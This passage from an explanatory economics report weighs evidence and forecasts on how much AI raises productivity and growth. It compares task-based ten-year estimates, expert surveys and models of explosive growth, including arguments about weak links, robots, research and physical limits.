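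Other kinds of investment have meanwhile weakened. Leaving out computers, communications equipment and data centres, private investment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and spending on building factories fell by 22 percent in the latest year after adjusting for costs. Higher interest rates, which the boom helps to cause, are probably part of the reason. Workers elsewhere may therefore be getting less new equipment than they otherwise would.

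### Europe

If AI were the main reason for faster American productivity growth, growth should have picked up somewhat in other rich countries too, since their companies can buy the same models. American productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year, faster than in the advanced European economies, according to Quartz. British productivity hardly grew in the first years after the pandemic, at least on the official figures. The comparison isn't decisive, because American companies adopted AI faster in some industries, the United States is home to most of the companies that sell it, and Europe had an energy crisis. But American productivity was growing faster than European productivity long before ChatGPT, which again suggests that something other than AI accounts for much of the gap.

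### Patterns across industries

Each explanation of the American pickup implies that different industries should have gained.

| Explanation | Where output per hour should speed up | When |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI at work | industries that use AI most | after they adopt it, and more as use deepens |
| Firms use staff they had held on to | wherever firms had spare staff, with or without AI | until the spare capacity runs out |
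| Workers moved to better jobs and new firms | industries with the most job changes and start-ups | from about 2021 |
| Data-centre building and higher share prices | construction, equipment makers, shops and restaurants | while the boom lasts |

Syverson looked for the pattern in the first row by comparing the share of each sector's companies that used AI in 2025 with the change in the sector's contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. Sectors that used more AI sped up more on average, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retailing weakened it most, because shops became much more productive while using little AI. Without retailing, the link was more than twice as strong, but Syverson admits that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is "thin statistical ice".

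Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, found that industries with more AI had faster productivity growth, but that AI use explained little of the national change. They ranked industries from the weakest contributor to the strongest and added up the contributions. Since 2022, the running total has stayed below zero until it covers about 64 percent of the economy, so the gains come from a small group of industries, mainly some information and business services. In the 1920s, by contrast, productivity growth sped up in nearly every branch of American manufacturing. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, also find that AI raises productivity in their main model, which uses the government's industry data.

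The information sector, which includes software, is the clearest case. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that the sector's output per hour has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the rest of the economy. Some of this growth may come from making AI rather than using it. Companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues, and a firm with a few thousand staff and billions in sales raises the sector's average. Making computers and chips similarly explained part of the speed-up in the late 1990s. The information sector is also small, with about 2 percent of American jobs, so even productivity growth of 10 percent a year there would add only 0.2 points to the national rate.

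In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) suggest watching the gap in productivity growth between industries highly exposed to AI (information, finance, and professional and business services) and those barely exposed, such as construction and restaurants. Productivity is growing faster in the highly exposed industries, but it was before generative AI too, and the trends in both groups have been fairly steady. A widening gap would be evidence that AI is having an effect.

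The highly exposed industries have about a quarter of private-sector jobs. If AI use there accounted for the whole rise in national productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.3 percent a year, and growth in other industries had not changed, productivity growth in the exposed industries would have increased by roughly 3 percentage points. A change that large would be plain in the data by now. If AI accounted for only a tenth of the rise, as Furman's estimate implies, their growth would have increased by about 0.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from the usual noise.

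The most convincing evidence would be a productivity gap that widened after firms adopted AI, appeared in finance and professional services as well as in software, and lasted through a year in which the economy slowed and firms had no spare staff. Even then, statisticians could credit some of AI's effect to the wrong industry or miss it. If a bank pays a software company for an AI tool, the gain may appear in banking or in software, depending on the price. In many services, statisticians calculate output from revenue, so a law firm that uses AI to do the same work for half the fee could look less productive unless the statisticians record the price cut correctly.

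## Ten-year forecasts for AI, and why they differ tenfold

AI's mark on the national statistics is still too faint to extrapolate, so most economists who forecast its effect build their estimates up from tasks. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, worked with four numbers:

TFP gain = share of the economy in tasks AI could help with × share of those tasks where using it pays × cost saving on each × labour's share of the cost

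If bookkeeping makes up 5 percent of a shop's costs and becomes 20 percent cheaper, the shop can do everything it did before for 1 percent less. Economists call the general version of this reasoning Hulten's theorem. The formula includes labour's share because AI saves workers' time but not the rent on their offices. For small gains, it gives almost the same answer as the speed-up formula.

Acemoglu calculated a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 6.8 percent.

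| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result if he changed only this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those where it pays | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | |

Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for every input, by factors of 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator for trying out other values. These factors multiply to about ten. The share of tasks AI could help with contributes most to the gap, and it is also where the two sources of evidence differ most.

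### Where the inputs come from

The 20 percent goes back to Eloundou and colleagues, who judged in 2023 whether a language model could greatly cut the time each task takes. A similar exercise by Gmyrek and colleagues gave 18.5 percent for rich countries. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks people do. By that method, a job that relies on reading and reasoning can count as exposed even if the worker spends much of the day on other things. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60 percent isn't a share of GDP, though they expect the two to be similar.

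About 62 percent of American workers have cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work). Putting the share of work that AI can help with at 60 percent therefore means assuming it can help with nearly everything these people do. That was a bold assumption about the chatbots of 2023, but it is much less bold for the agents of late 2026, and 20 percent now looks too low.

Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, such as software that inspects products through a camera, and found that it would be worth the cost in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied that share to AI in general for a whole decade. Aghion and Bunel object that costs will fall. Svanberg and colleagues themselves project that the share would reach about 50 percent in ten years if costs fell by 22 percent a year, and 80 percent if they halved every year.

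On cost alone, even 50 percent seems cautious. Baily, Byrne and colleagues calculate in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that the price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips fell by 24 percent a year from 2007 to 2024. Better algorithms also halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. But firms often don't use tools that would pay for themselves, so the share of tasks where AI is profitable is an upper limit on the share where people use it.

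Acemoglu put the cost saving at 27 percent by averaging Noy and Zhang's 40 percent for writing tasks and the 14 percent gain in the American call centre. Aghion and Bunel raised the call-centre figure to 25 percent, because the gain grew over the first few months, and added the 56 percent from the early trial of GitHub Copilot, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow. Both averages are rough, because they mix cuts in time with gains in output per hour. If Coupé and Wu's lower estimate is right, even 27 percent is too high for the tools those trials tested, though newer tools should do better.

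Acemoglu also thinks the trials overstate the gains to expect from AI, because they mostly cover tasks that are easy to learn and whose results anyone can check. Later gains would have to come from tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success, such as deciding how to treat a patient with several illnesses. Allowing for this, he cuts his forecast to under 0.53 percent.

### Three scenarios for 2030

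*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar calculation into a fuller model of the economy. Its three scenarios start from the same measures of AI use in mid-2026 and differ in how fast things change from there. The paper, which Anthropic's own institute published, gives no probabilities for them.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
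|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **TFP, compared with no AI** | **+0.7%** | **+3.1%** | **+13.4%** |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
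| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

These gains build up over six years rather than ten, so even the modest scenario is faster than Acemoglu's forecast. From the modest to the extreme column, each of the first three inputs rises by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5, and none of them accounts for most of the difference.

GDP rises by much more than TFP in this model. Part of the difference comes from the bakery effect described in the first section, where firms buy more equipment because it now earns more. The rest arises because software, a form of capital, takes over tasks from workers, who can then produce something else. In the substantial scenario the economy ends up with 14 percent more capital than it would have had without AI, and in the extreme one with 56 percent more. If investors were slower to supply that capital, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario would be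 nearer 21 percent.

AI's estimated effect so far provides a check on all these forecasts. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of American work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. With the gains they assume for each task, the formula implies that AI had raised TFP by roughly 0.3 percent. After firms invest in response, that would mean about half a percent more output per hour, which Furman also guessed using a different method.

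If that is right, AI had already delivered nearly half of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years, and his forecast is probably too low. The extreme scenario looks hard to reach because AI's share of all work would have to grow 21-fold in three and a half years, from 1.4 percent to 30 percent. The modest scenario needs only a threefold rise.

Both of the mid-2026 readings are shaky. The 14 percent comes from how people use Claude, with assistance counting half as much as full automation. The tenth is Korinek and colleagues' judgement from surveys of firms, and those surveys differ widely. Baily and colleagues report that 17 percent of American firms used AI in March 2026 according to the Census Bureau, but 88 percent did in late 2025 according to the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey's sample leans heavily towards large companies. In a Gallup poll, half of American workers had used AI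 at work, but only 13 percent used it daily.

### Goldman Sachs and the Congressional Budget Office

In March 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. They judged that two thirds of jobs were exposed to some degree and that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. If a quarter of all work took no time, the speed-up formula would give 33 percent more output per hour. Their forecast compounds to 16 percent, which isn't extravagant given their assumptions, but it depends mostly on the estimate that AI could take over up to a quarter of work.

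The CBO is far more cautious. In its 2026 projections, AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in American business over the coming decade, only slightly more than Acemoglu expects.

Other methods give forecasts in between. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected gains for 65 American industries and put the total at up to 0.9 percentage points a year. The gains were largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work, which raises the possibility of a Baumol effect. Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast without analysing tasks, by supposing that AI would match an earlier technology. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe in the 1920s as electricity spread, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom. This method attributes the whole rise in each period to one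 technology, and it assumes an answer to the main question, whether AI is as important as electricity.

| Forecast | Measure | Extra growth a year | Extra after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 points | 0.7% |
| CBO, 2026 | TFP, business | 0.1 | 1% |
| Aghion and Bunel, tasks | TFP | 0.68 | 7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, if AI matches computers | output per hour | 0.8 | 8% |
| Filippucci and colleagues | TFP | up to 0.9 | up to 9% |
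| Aghion and Bunel, if AI matches electricity | output per hour | 1.3 | 14% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | output per hour | about 1.5 | 16% |

(For comparison with the output-per-hour rows, the TFP gains need to be about half as large again.)

Goldman's forecast is difficult to test because the ten years start only when adoption becomes widespread. If they had started in 2023 and the forecast were right, output per hour would now be growing by about 3 percent a year, 1.5 points faster than in the 2010s. It grew by 2.4 percent in the latest year, and part of the improvement began before ChatGPT existed. So either the decade hasn't started or the forecast was too high. The CBO's forecast of 0.1 points is also hard to test, because an effect that small couldn't be distinguished from revisions to the official figures.

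### What economists, AI staff and superforecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers and 38 "superforecasters", most of whom had ranked in the top 2 percent of a large forecasting tournament. They also surveyed 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

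Everyone forecast American GDP growth twice, once as they expected it and once assuming "rapid" progress. In the rapid case, by 2030 AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people and as cheaply and reliably, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives the median forecasts, with company staff and policy researchers grouped as AI experts.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI | Range for 2045–49, rapid AI |
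|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The range in the last column runs from respondents' median 10th-percentile estimate of growth to their median 90th-percentile estimate. Economists put the probability of the rapid case at 14 percent, and superforecasters put it at 12.6 percent.

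Economists similarly expected TFP to grow by 1.2 percent a year in the late 2020s, or 2.0 percent if AI advanced rapidly, compared with about 1 percent in the years before the survey.

Economists expect growth of only 3.5 percent even if machines beat people at most work. That is slower than the American economy grew, on average, between 1951 and 1973. The reason they gave most often was slow adoption, as happened with electrification and the personal computer. They also cited an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

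Forecasters disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it would arrive. Disagreement about capabilities accounted for only 5.2 percent of the spread in their forecasts, according to a summary thread quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Evidence on weak links and adoption is more useful than another prediction about the next model, because people who agree on what AI will be able to do still expect very different growth.

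The survey has weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited finished it. When they pooled the answers, they counted any growth forecast above 10 percent as 10 percent, so the pooled results don't show how high the most optimistic AI experts went. The median forecasts are also close to past growth, as official forecasts were in 1997, when the trend had changed.

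In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults about AI itself, such as when it would be able to run a small online business and how much time it would save, and fed the answers into their model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent by 2030, with half of the results between 3 and 10 percent. The public in the other survey forecast only 3.5 percent for the late 2020s, even with rapid AI. The samples and questions differ, but people may also not have worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or the model may overestimate how much growth AI use produces.

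### New products and faster research

The task formula counts only savings on work that people already do. In 1995 it would have counted the hours that email saves on typing and posting letters, but not the gains from search engines or online shopping, because nobody was doing those tasks yet. This is a serious omission, because new goods have been a large part of growth over two centuries. But some new products can add to GDP while doing harm. Acemoglu gives the example of algorithms that manipulate people online.

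The formula also leaves out research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues compare three kinds of invention in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025). The light bulb raised output per hour while it spread, then stopped adding to growth once everyone had it. The dynamo, a general-purpose technology, kept adding to growth for longer. The microscope made invention itself more productive by helping scientists discover things. They argue that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

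They say AI can help researchers by filling in damaged parts of telescope images, extracting opinions from millions of documents, simulating a drug trial or a factory in advance, and drafting grant applications. As evidence that this is under way, they note that scientists account for a far larger share of Claude use than of the workforce. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have also mentioned AI in connection with research when speaking to investors.

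This is evidence that researchers use AI, but it doesn't show that they discover more. The rise in AI patents, which Baily and colleagues also cite, began in 2018 and had levelled off by 2019, well before ChatGPT. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a measurement, finding that software and software research accounted for half of the 2 percent yearly growth in American output per hour from 2017 to 2024. But most software in those years had little to do with generative AI. In the abstract of a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, the paper's co-author Jonathan Haskel gives a central estimate that AI will add as much as 1 point a year to growth in output per hour in America and 0.3 points in Europe.

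Sceptics reply that faster research takes a long time to matter, because ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues build this into their model with an estimate from Bloom and colleagues:

long-run gain in ideas = (gain in research effort)^0.35

By this formula, permanently doubling research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas, and with it output per hour, by about 27 percent. A tenfold gain would take about 700 times the effort. In the extreme scenario, research effort rises by about a third, which would eventually add 10 percent to the stock of ideas, but only 0.6 percent by 2030.

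Much research also happens in laboratories. Aghion and Bunel note that someone still has to make and test each new material proposed by GNoME, a Google DeepMind system.

The 700-fold figure could be higher, because Korinek and colleagues tie research effort to the size of the economy. If AI could do most research itself, effort might rise far more than GDP. They also leave out the possibility that research improves AI, which then does more research, and they say their estimate of the research channel is probably a lower bound.

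Baily and colleagues themselves raise a doubt that seems harder to answer. The boost from earlier digital technology may be fading, so generative AI may have to replace it just to keep productivity growth at its current rate.

### How far the extreme scenario is from tenfold

In the extreme scenario, GDP at the start of 2030 is 49 percent above its 2024 level. Output per worker rises more, by about 60 percent, because fewer people have jobs. If growth then stayed at 15.4 percent a year, GDP would reach 2.8 times its 2024 level in 2034 and ten times its 2024 level in about 2042.

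The model also covers an extreme case in which AI does every cognitive task at no cost, everyone finds work in the remaining 38 percent of jobs, and investors supply all the capital that firms want at today's rate of return. Output per worker would then be about seven times as high as without AI. That result depends on how easily people can replace expensive work with cheap work. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5. At 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, output per worker would be only 3.7 times as high.

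Making office work free wouldn't be enough for a tenfold productivity gain under either assumption. The rest of the gain would have to come from construction, care, repair, transport and other physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid advances in robotics out of their model, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

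## The argument that AI could bring explosive growth, and the reply

The case for explosive growth adds capable robots to the previous section's assumption of free office work, so that machines could do everything people do for pay. Davidson made this case at length in his 2021 report. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, weighed the arguments on both sides for the research group Epoch AI. Like Davidson, they set the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year, measured from the previous peak in world output so that a rebound after a disaster doesn't count.

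They report that Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, given sufficiently advanced AI. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against placing much confidence in that figure.

### The case, premise by premise

The argument has four premises. Machines can do every task that people do for pay. Owners can copy or build more machine workers whenever that pays. Higher output provides the money for more of them. Machines also do the research, so technology improves faster.

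Today, investors can buy more equipment but can't add people to the workforce. A bakery that doubles its ovens without hiring gets less than twice the bread, and a country that keeps adding equipment to the same workforce gains less from each addition. If machines could also do the bakers' work, an investor could double ovens and bakers together and get twice the bread. Growth would then depend mostly on how quickly the economy could turn output into new machines.

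Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how fast that could be. They start from the usual formula for output, Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, but count AI workers in L along with people, and they let part of each year's investment go on adding AI workers. Even if technology (A) never improves, growth reaches 30 percent a year when

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

At a savings rate of 20 percent, which is normal in Western countries, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated that chips able to do as many calculations as a human brain would also cost about that much.

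But the $15,000 covers only the machine's brain, not a body, and the formula assumes that machines wear out slowly. The "decent" robot from the section on robots costs $50,000, does the work of nearly two people and lasts four years. With those numbers, and 5 percent yearly wear on other capital, the same model gives growth of about 4 percent a year. With the "very good" robot, which costs $20,000, does the work of 3.5 people and lasts five years, it gives about 44 percent. So the result depends heavily on how cheap and durable robots become, which nobody knows yet.

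The fourth premise can make growth speed up year after year. By Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, which is close to the one Korinek and colleagues use, doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 percent. Suppose the economy doubles all its machines, including those that do research. Production doubles, and better technology adds another 25 percent, so output is 2.5 times as high. The extra output allows a larger expansion next time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 24 years and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 years. Economists call this a singularity. Output can't become infinite, so the formula must stop describing the economy at some point, but growth could become very fast before then.

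This can hold even if twice the machines produce less than twice as much. If a shortage of land, for example, meant that doubling the machines raised production only 1.6 times, the 25 percent gain from research would still double total production. Below 1.6, growth would slow down.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that the switch to full automation could by itself cause a burst of growth. If it raised output tenfold in less than nine years, growth would average 30 percent a year over that period, even if output then stopped rising.

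### What recent AI progress supports

The premises look much stronger for computer work now than they did in 2021. AI agents can complete much longer software tasks, and running another copy of a model takes only more chips. METR's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is some evidence for the fourth premise.

For physical work, the first premise isn't true yet, since the few humanoid robots in paid jobs mostly move things. Full automation needs cheap robots that can do jobs like rewiring an old house.

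The research loop, in which AI improves AI, could also stall. The model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) allows for shortages of people, computing power and data. If AI agents can do only some parts of research, the supply of people limits the rest, and laboratories already use much of their computing power for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making each automated researcher more capable from making it run on less computing power. Efficiency gains work like population growth, because the same chips can then run more researchers. Without them the number of researchers is fixed, and in the paper's model a fixed number can't keep progress growing exponentially, however capable they become.

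### Has growth risen tenfold before?

Davidson also argues that history offers some precedent for a tenfold rise in growth, to 30 percent a year, because growth once rose from about 0.3 percent to about 3 percent. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, agrees that growth sped up enormously. If incomes had always grown at modern rates, people in the distant past would have been too poor to feed themselves.

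He objects to using the ratio because nobody knows the ancient growth rate well. If it was 0.1 percent, growth has risen thirtyfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. By the same reasoning, there would be a precedent for growth of 90 percent in the first case and of any size in the second. The record reliably shows only that growth rose by about 3 percentage points. Another 3 points would bring it to about 6 percent a year, and output would take 40 years to grow tenfold.

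Davidson accepted part of this and relied less on the ratio afterwards. But he imagined two economists in 1600 debating whether growth could ever reach 3 percent. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, so it could do so again. The other replies that the only precedent is a rise of 0.3 percentage points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years sounds crazy. The first economist would have been right. The example is a good reason not to dismiss 30 percent growth, though it doesn't make such growth likely.

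Benjamin Jones also pointed out that growth of 30 percent a year would make people about 1,000 times richer after 25 years (strictly, about 700 times). Americans today are only about 100 times richer than someone on the edge of starvation, so he describes this as ten times all the gains in history. Since growth compounds, it is fairer to count tenfold increases, with two in the whole of history and three in those 25 years. By that measure, the gains would be one and a half times those of all history, which is still very hard to picture in a single generation. Airports, aircraft and pilots would become obsolete almost as soon as they were ready, and owners and unions would resist.

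Davidson thinks the first hundredfold rise might need less upheaval. World output per person is about $10,000 a year, and some people already spend $1 million a year. If AI let everyone live like them, output would rise a hundredfold with little new invention. Doing that in 18 years would take growth of about 30 percent a year. The argument is strongest for advice, teaching, therapy and entertainment, where AI could give everyone what only the rich can afford now. It is weaker for houses, jets and beachfront land. Even the expert services Davidson has in mind would eventually become so cheap that having more of them would add little.

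### Weak links in a formula

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) had already argued that activities which are hard to improve could hold growth down, while also showing that fully automating production and research could make it explode. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built the argument into a model and fitted it to American data. Their output formula is

Y = Z × (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

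Here Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done, the a's measure each task's importance, and Z is everything else that affects productivity. The elasticity of substitution is σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3, close to the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found for software.

In a simple example, an economy has two equally important tasks and one unit of each, so output is 1. People do one task and machines do the other. The table shows output as the machines get better while the human task stays at one unit.

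| Machine task | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 units | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 |
| 100 units | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited |

Below 1, the elasticity puts a ceiling on output. At 0.3, most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling.

In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. The gain comes after the switch, as machines continue to get cheaper relative to people, because the two cost the same at the moment of switching. If a clerk and a machine both cost $20 for a batch of invoices, and the machine's cost then falls by 3.6 percent a year relative to the clerk's, after 20 years the machine costs less than half as much as the clerk.

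### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks of each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. In American business as a whole, the share of tasks done by machines rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Combining this with official data, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

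These estimates underlie their finding that at least 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950 would disappear if machines had taken over no new tasks. Machines would have become so good at their existing tasks that almost no income would go to capital, and improving them further would add almost nothing. In reality, capital's share of income rose to 42 percent because machines kept taking over new tasks.

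The 87 percent figure depends on the inputs. At an elasticity of 0.1, the loss falls to 57 percent. If machines had taken over tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT reported, their estimated lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result would disappear. Jones and Tonetti warned in their January 2026 draft that the ChatGPT measure was the key "weak link" in their results. In that draft, the lead was at least 5 points and freezing automation eliminated essentially all TFP growth. They still warned in the March version, which gave the 87 percent figure, that the numbers might change. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the newest version, *Past Automation and Future AI*, on 23 November 2026.

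### Unlimited software

The model also gives a quick answer to what happens if AI makes some activity free. If that activity earns a share s of GDP and the rest of the economy produces exactly what it did before, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, unlimited software would make the country about 2 percent richer, which is the figure Charles Jones gives in his talks. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would add less than 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti put all the work that a person could do at a computer at a third of GDP, and automating it would add 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3.

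These results seem to contradict the previous section, where free cognitive work raised output per worker several times over. They differ mainly because this formula leaves the displaced workers idle. In the last column of the table, those workers move to the remaining jobs, where they are assumed to be as productive as the people already doing them, and firms invest until capital earns what it does today.

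| Elasticity | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work, nobody moves | Unlimited cognitive work, workers move and firms invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 4 times |
| 0.75 | +6% | 3.4 times | 16 times |

The 18 percent is the initial effect, before the economy adjusts, so it is not a ceiling on what AI can do. If displaced workers move into the remaining work and the elasticity is 0.3, a tenfold gain would require machines to take over about 80 percent of human work, measured by pay.

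The software estimate also covers only the tasks that software does now. A program that takes over a bookkeeper's job automates a new task, and the accounting since 1950 suggests that most of the gain comes from automating new tasks.

### Slow growth or an explosion around 2060

Jones and Tonetti simulated the future twice. In both simulations better machines lead to more research, and research leads to better machines.

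| | AI continues the past pattern | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Human tasks that pass to machines each year | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | in 2060, 13% above a steady 2% trend | infinite by about 2060 |

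Growth explodes in the last column only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If people must always do 3 percent of them, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people themselves improve, about half a percent a year. In the slow simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not machines will one day do everything.

Growth explodes in these simulations if a certain ratio is above 1. The numerator is the rate at which people get better at their tasks plus 1.43 times the rate at which tasks pass to machines, and the denominator is the economy's growth rate. The ratio is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) / 3, or about 0.98, for the past pattern and about 2 for the computer industry. If 2 percent of human tasks passed to machines each year instead of 1.7, the first simulation would also end in an explosion, though in the distant future. ChatGPT estimated the rate at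 which tasks pass to machines from lists of tasks, so that rate is a shaky basis for choosing between the two simulations.

The figures have changed between versions. In the January draft, the slow case put output 19 percent above trend in 2060. By May, Charles Jones's slides showed growth in the fast case reaching 13 percent by 2040, instead of nearly 10 percent. Actual growth is already below the fast case, which starts above 4 percent, about twice the recent American rate.

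Charles Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In his journal article he writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the article.

### What the critics think the model leaves out

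The blogger Bayesian Investor heard Jones speak in 2026 and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He thinks robots that can do general work as well as a typical person will arrive around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they can show little of the effect of recent AI. Their list of tasks that people will probably keep for decades includes calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. The elasticity would then matter much less, because people would no longer be the scarce links.

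This reply is coherent, but it depends on when the robots arrive. Even if Tesla meets its latest target of a very useful robot in late 2027, it would have only about two years to develop one that can do a nurse's or an electrician's whole job.

Coey criticises Jones and Tonetti's model more broadly. In the model, new ideas improve all machine work at once, in fixed proportions, but in a real economy inventors would pursue the most profitable ideas, and automating the last tasks that need people would be extremely profitable. The model has no separate stock of digital workers that companies could expand freely. It also treats people and machines as substitutes within each task, although an AI assistant might help an electrician work faster. Its formula for discovering ideas stays the same whether or not AI changes how scientists work.

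People would also reorganise around whatever became scarce. If waiters are expensive, restaurants switch to counter service. That raises the elasticity between tasks, and at 0.75 instead of 0.25 the ceiling in the table above is more than six times as high. Jones and Tonetti reply that in their model this elasticity can't be higher than the one between capital and labour, which a survey of many studies puts at about 0.3 and other recent estimates put at 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates already reflect reorganisation, because they cover decades in which firms adapted to scarce workers. But they all come from times when machines could do only part of the work.

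*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and invention, describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. The rate of automation therefore matters as much as the elasticity, and the two camps disagree more about the rate.

### Energy, land, law and customers

Even with perfect robots, some things can't be copied. The tenfold economy in the first section needed about 6 billion robots that each did the work of five people. If each used 500 watts around the clock, together they would need about 26,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, a little less than the world generates now. Supply would have to grow about 3 percent a year to nearly double in 20 years, which is demanding but not unusual. Supplying the robots with materials would be harder. If they made ten times as many goods with the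 same materials in each, mines and steelworks would have to grow tenfold too, and a new mine often takes more than a decade to open.

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite such limits rarely say at what growth rate they would start to matter. By their formula, growth can keep speeding up as long as doubling the machines multiplies production by at least 1.6. Land and minerals probably earn too small a share of income today to prevent that. But if machines made everything else cheap, land and minerals would limit production, and their owners would collect a growing share of income. Conversable Economist similarly argues that AI won't create more land or natural resources.

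Some services don't improve when more machines do them. Benjamin Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which would free drivers but wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and more of them might just cause traffic jams. Research also involves waiting. If an AI physicist needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, builders would have to finish one first.

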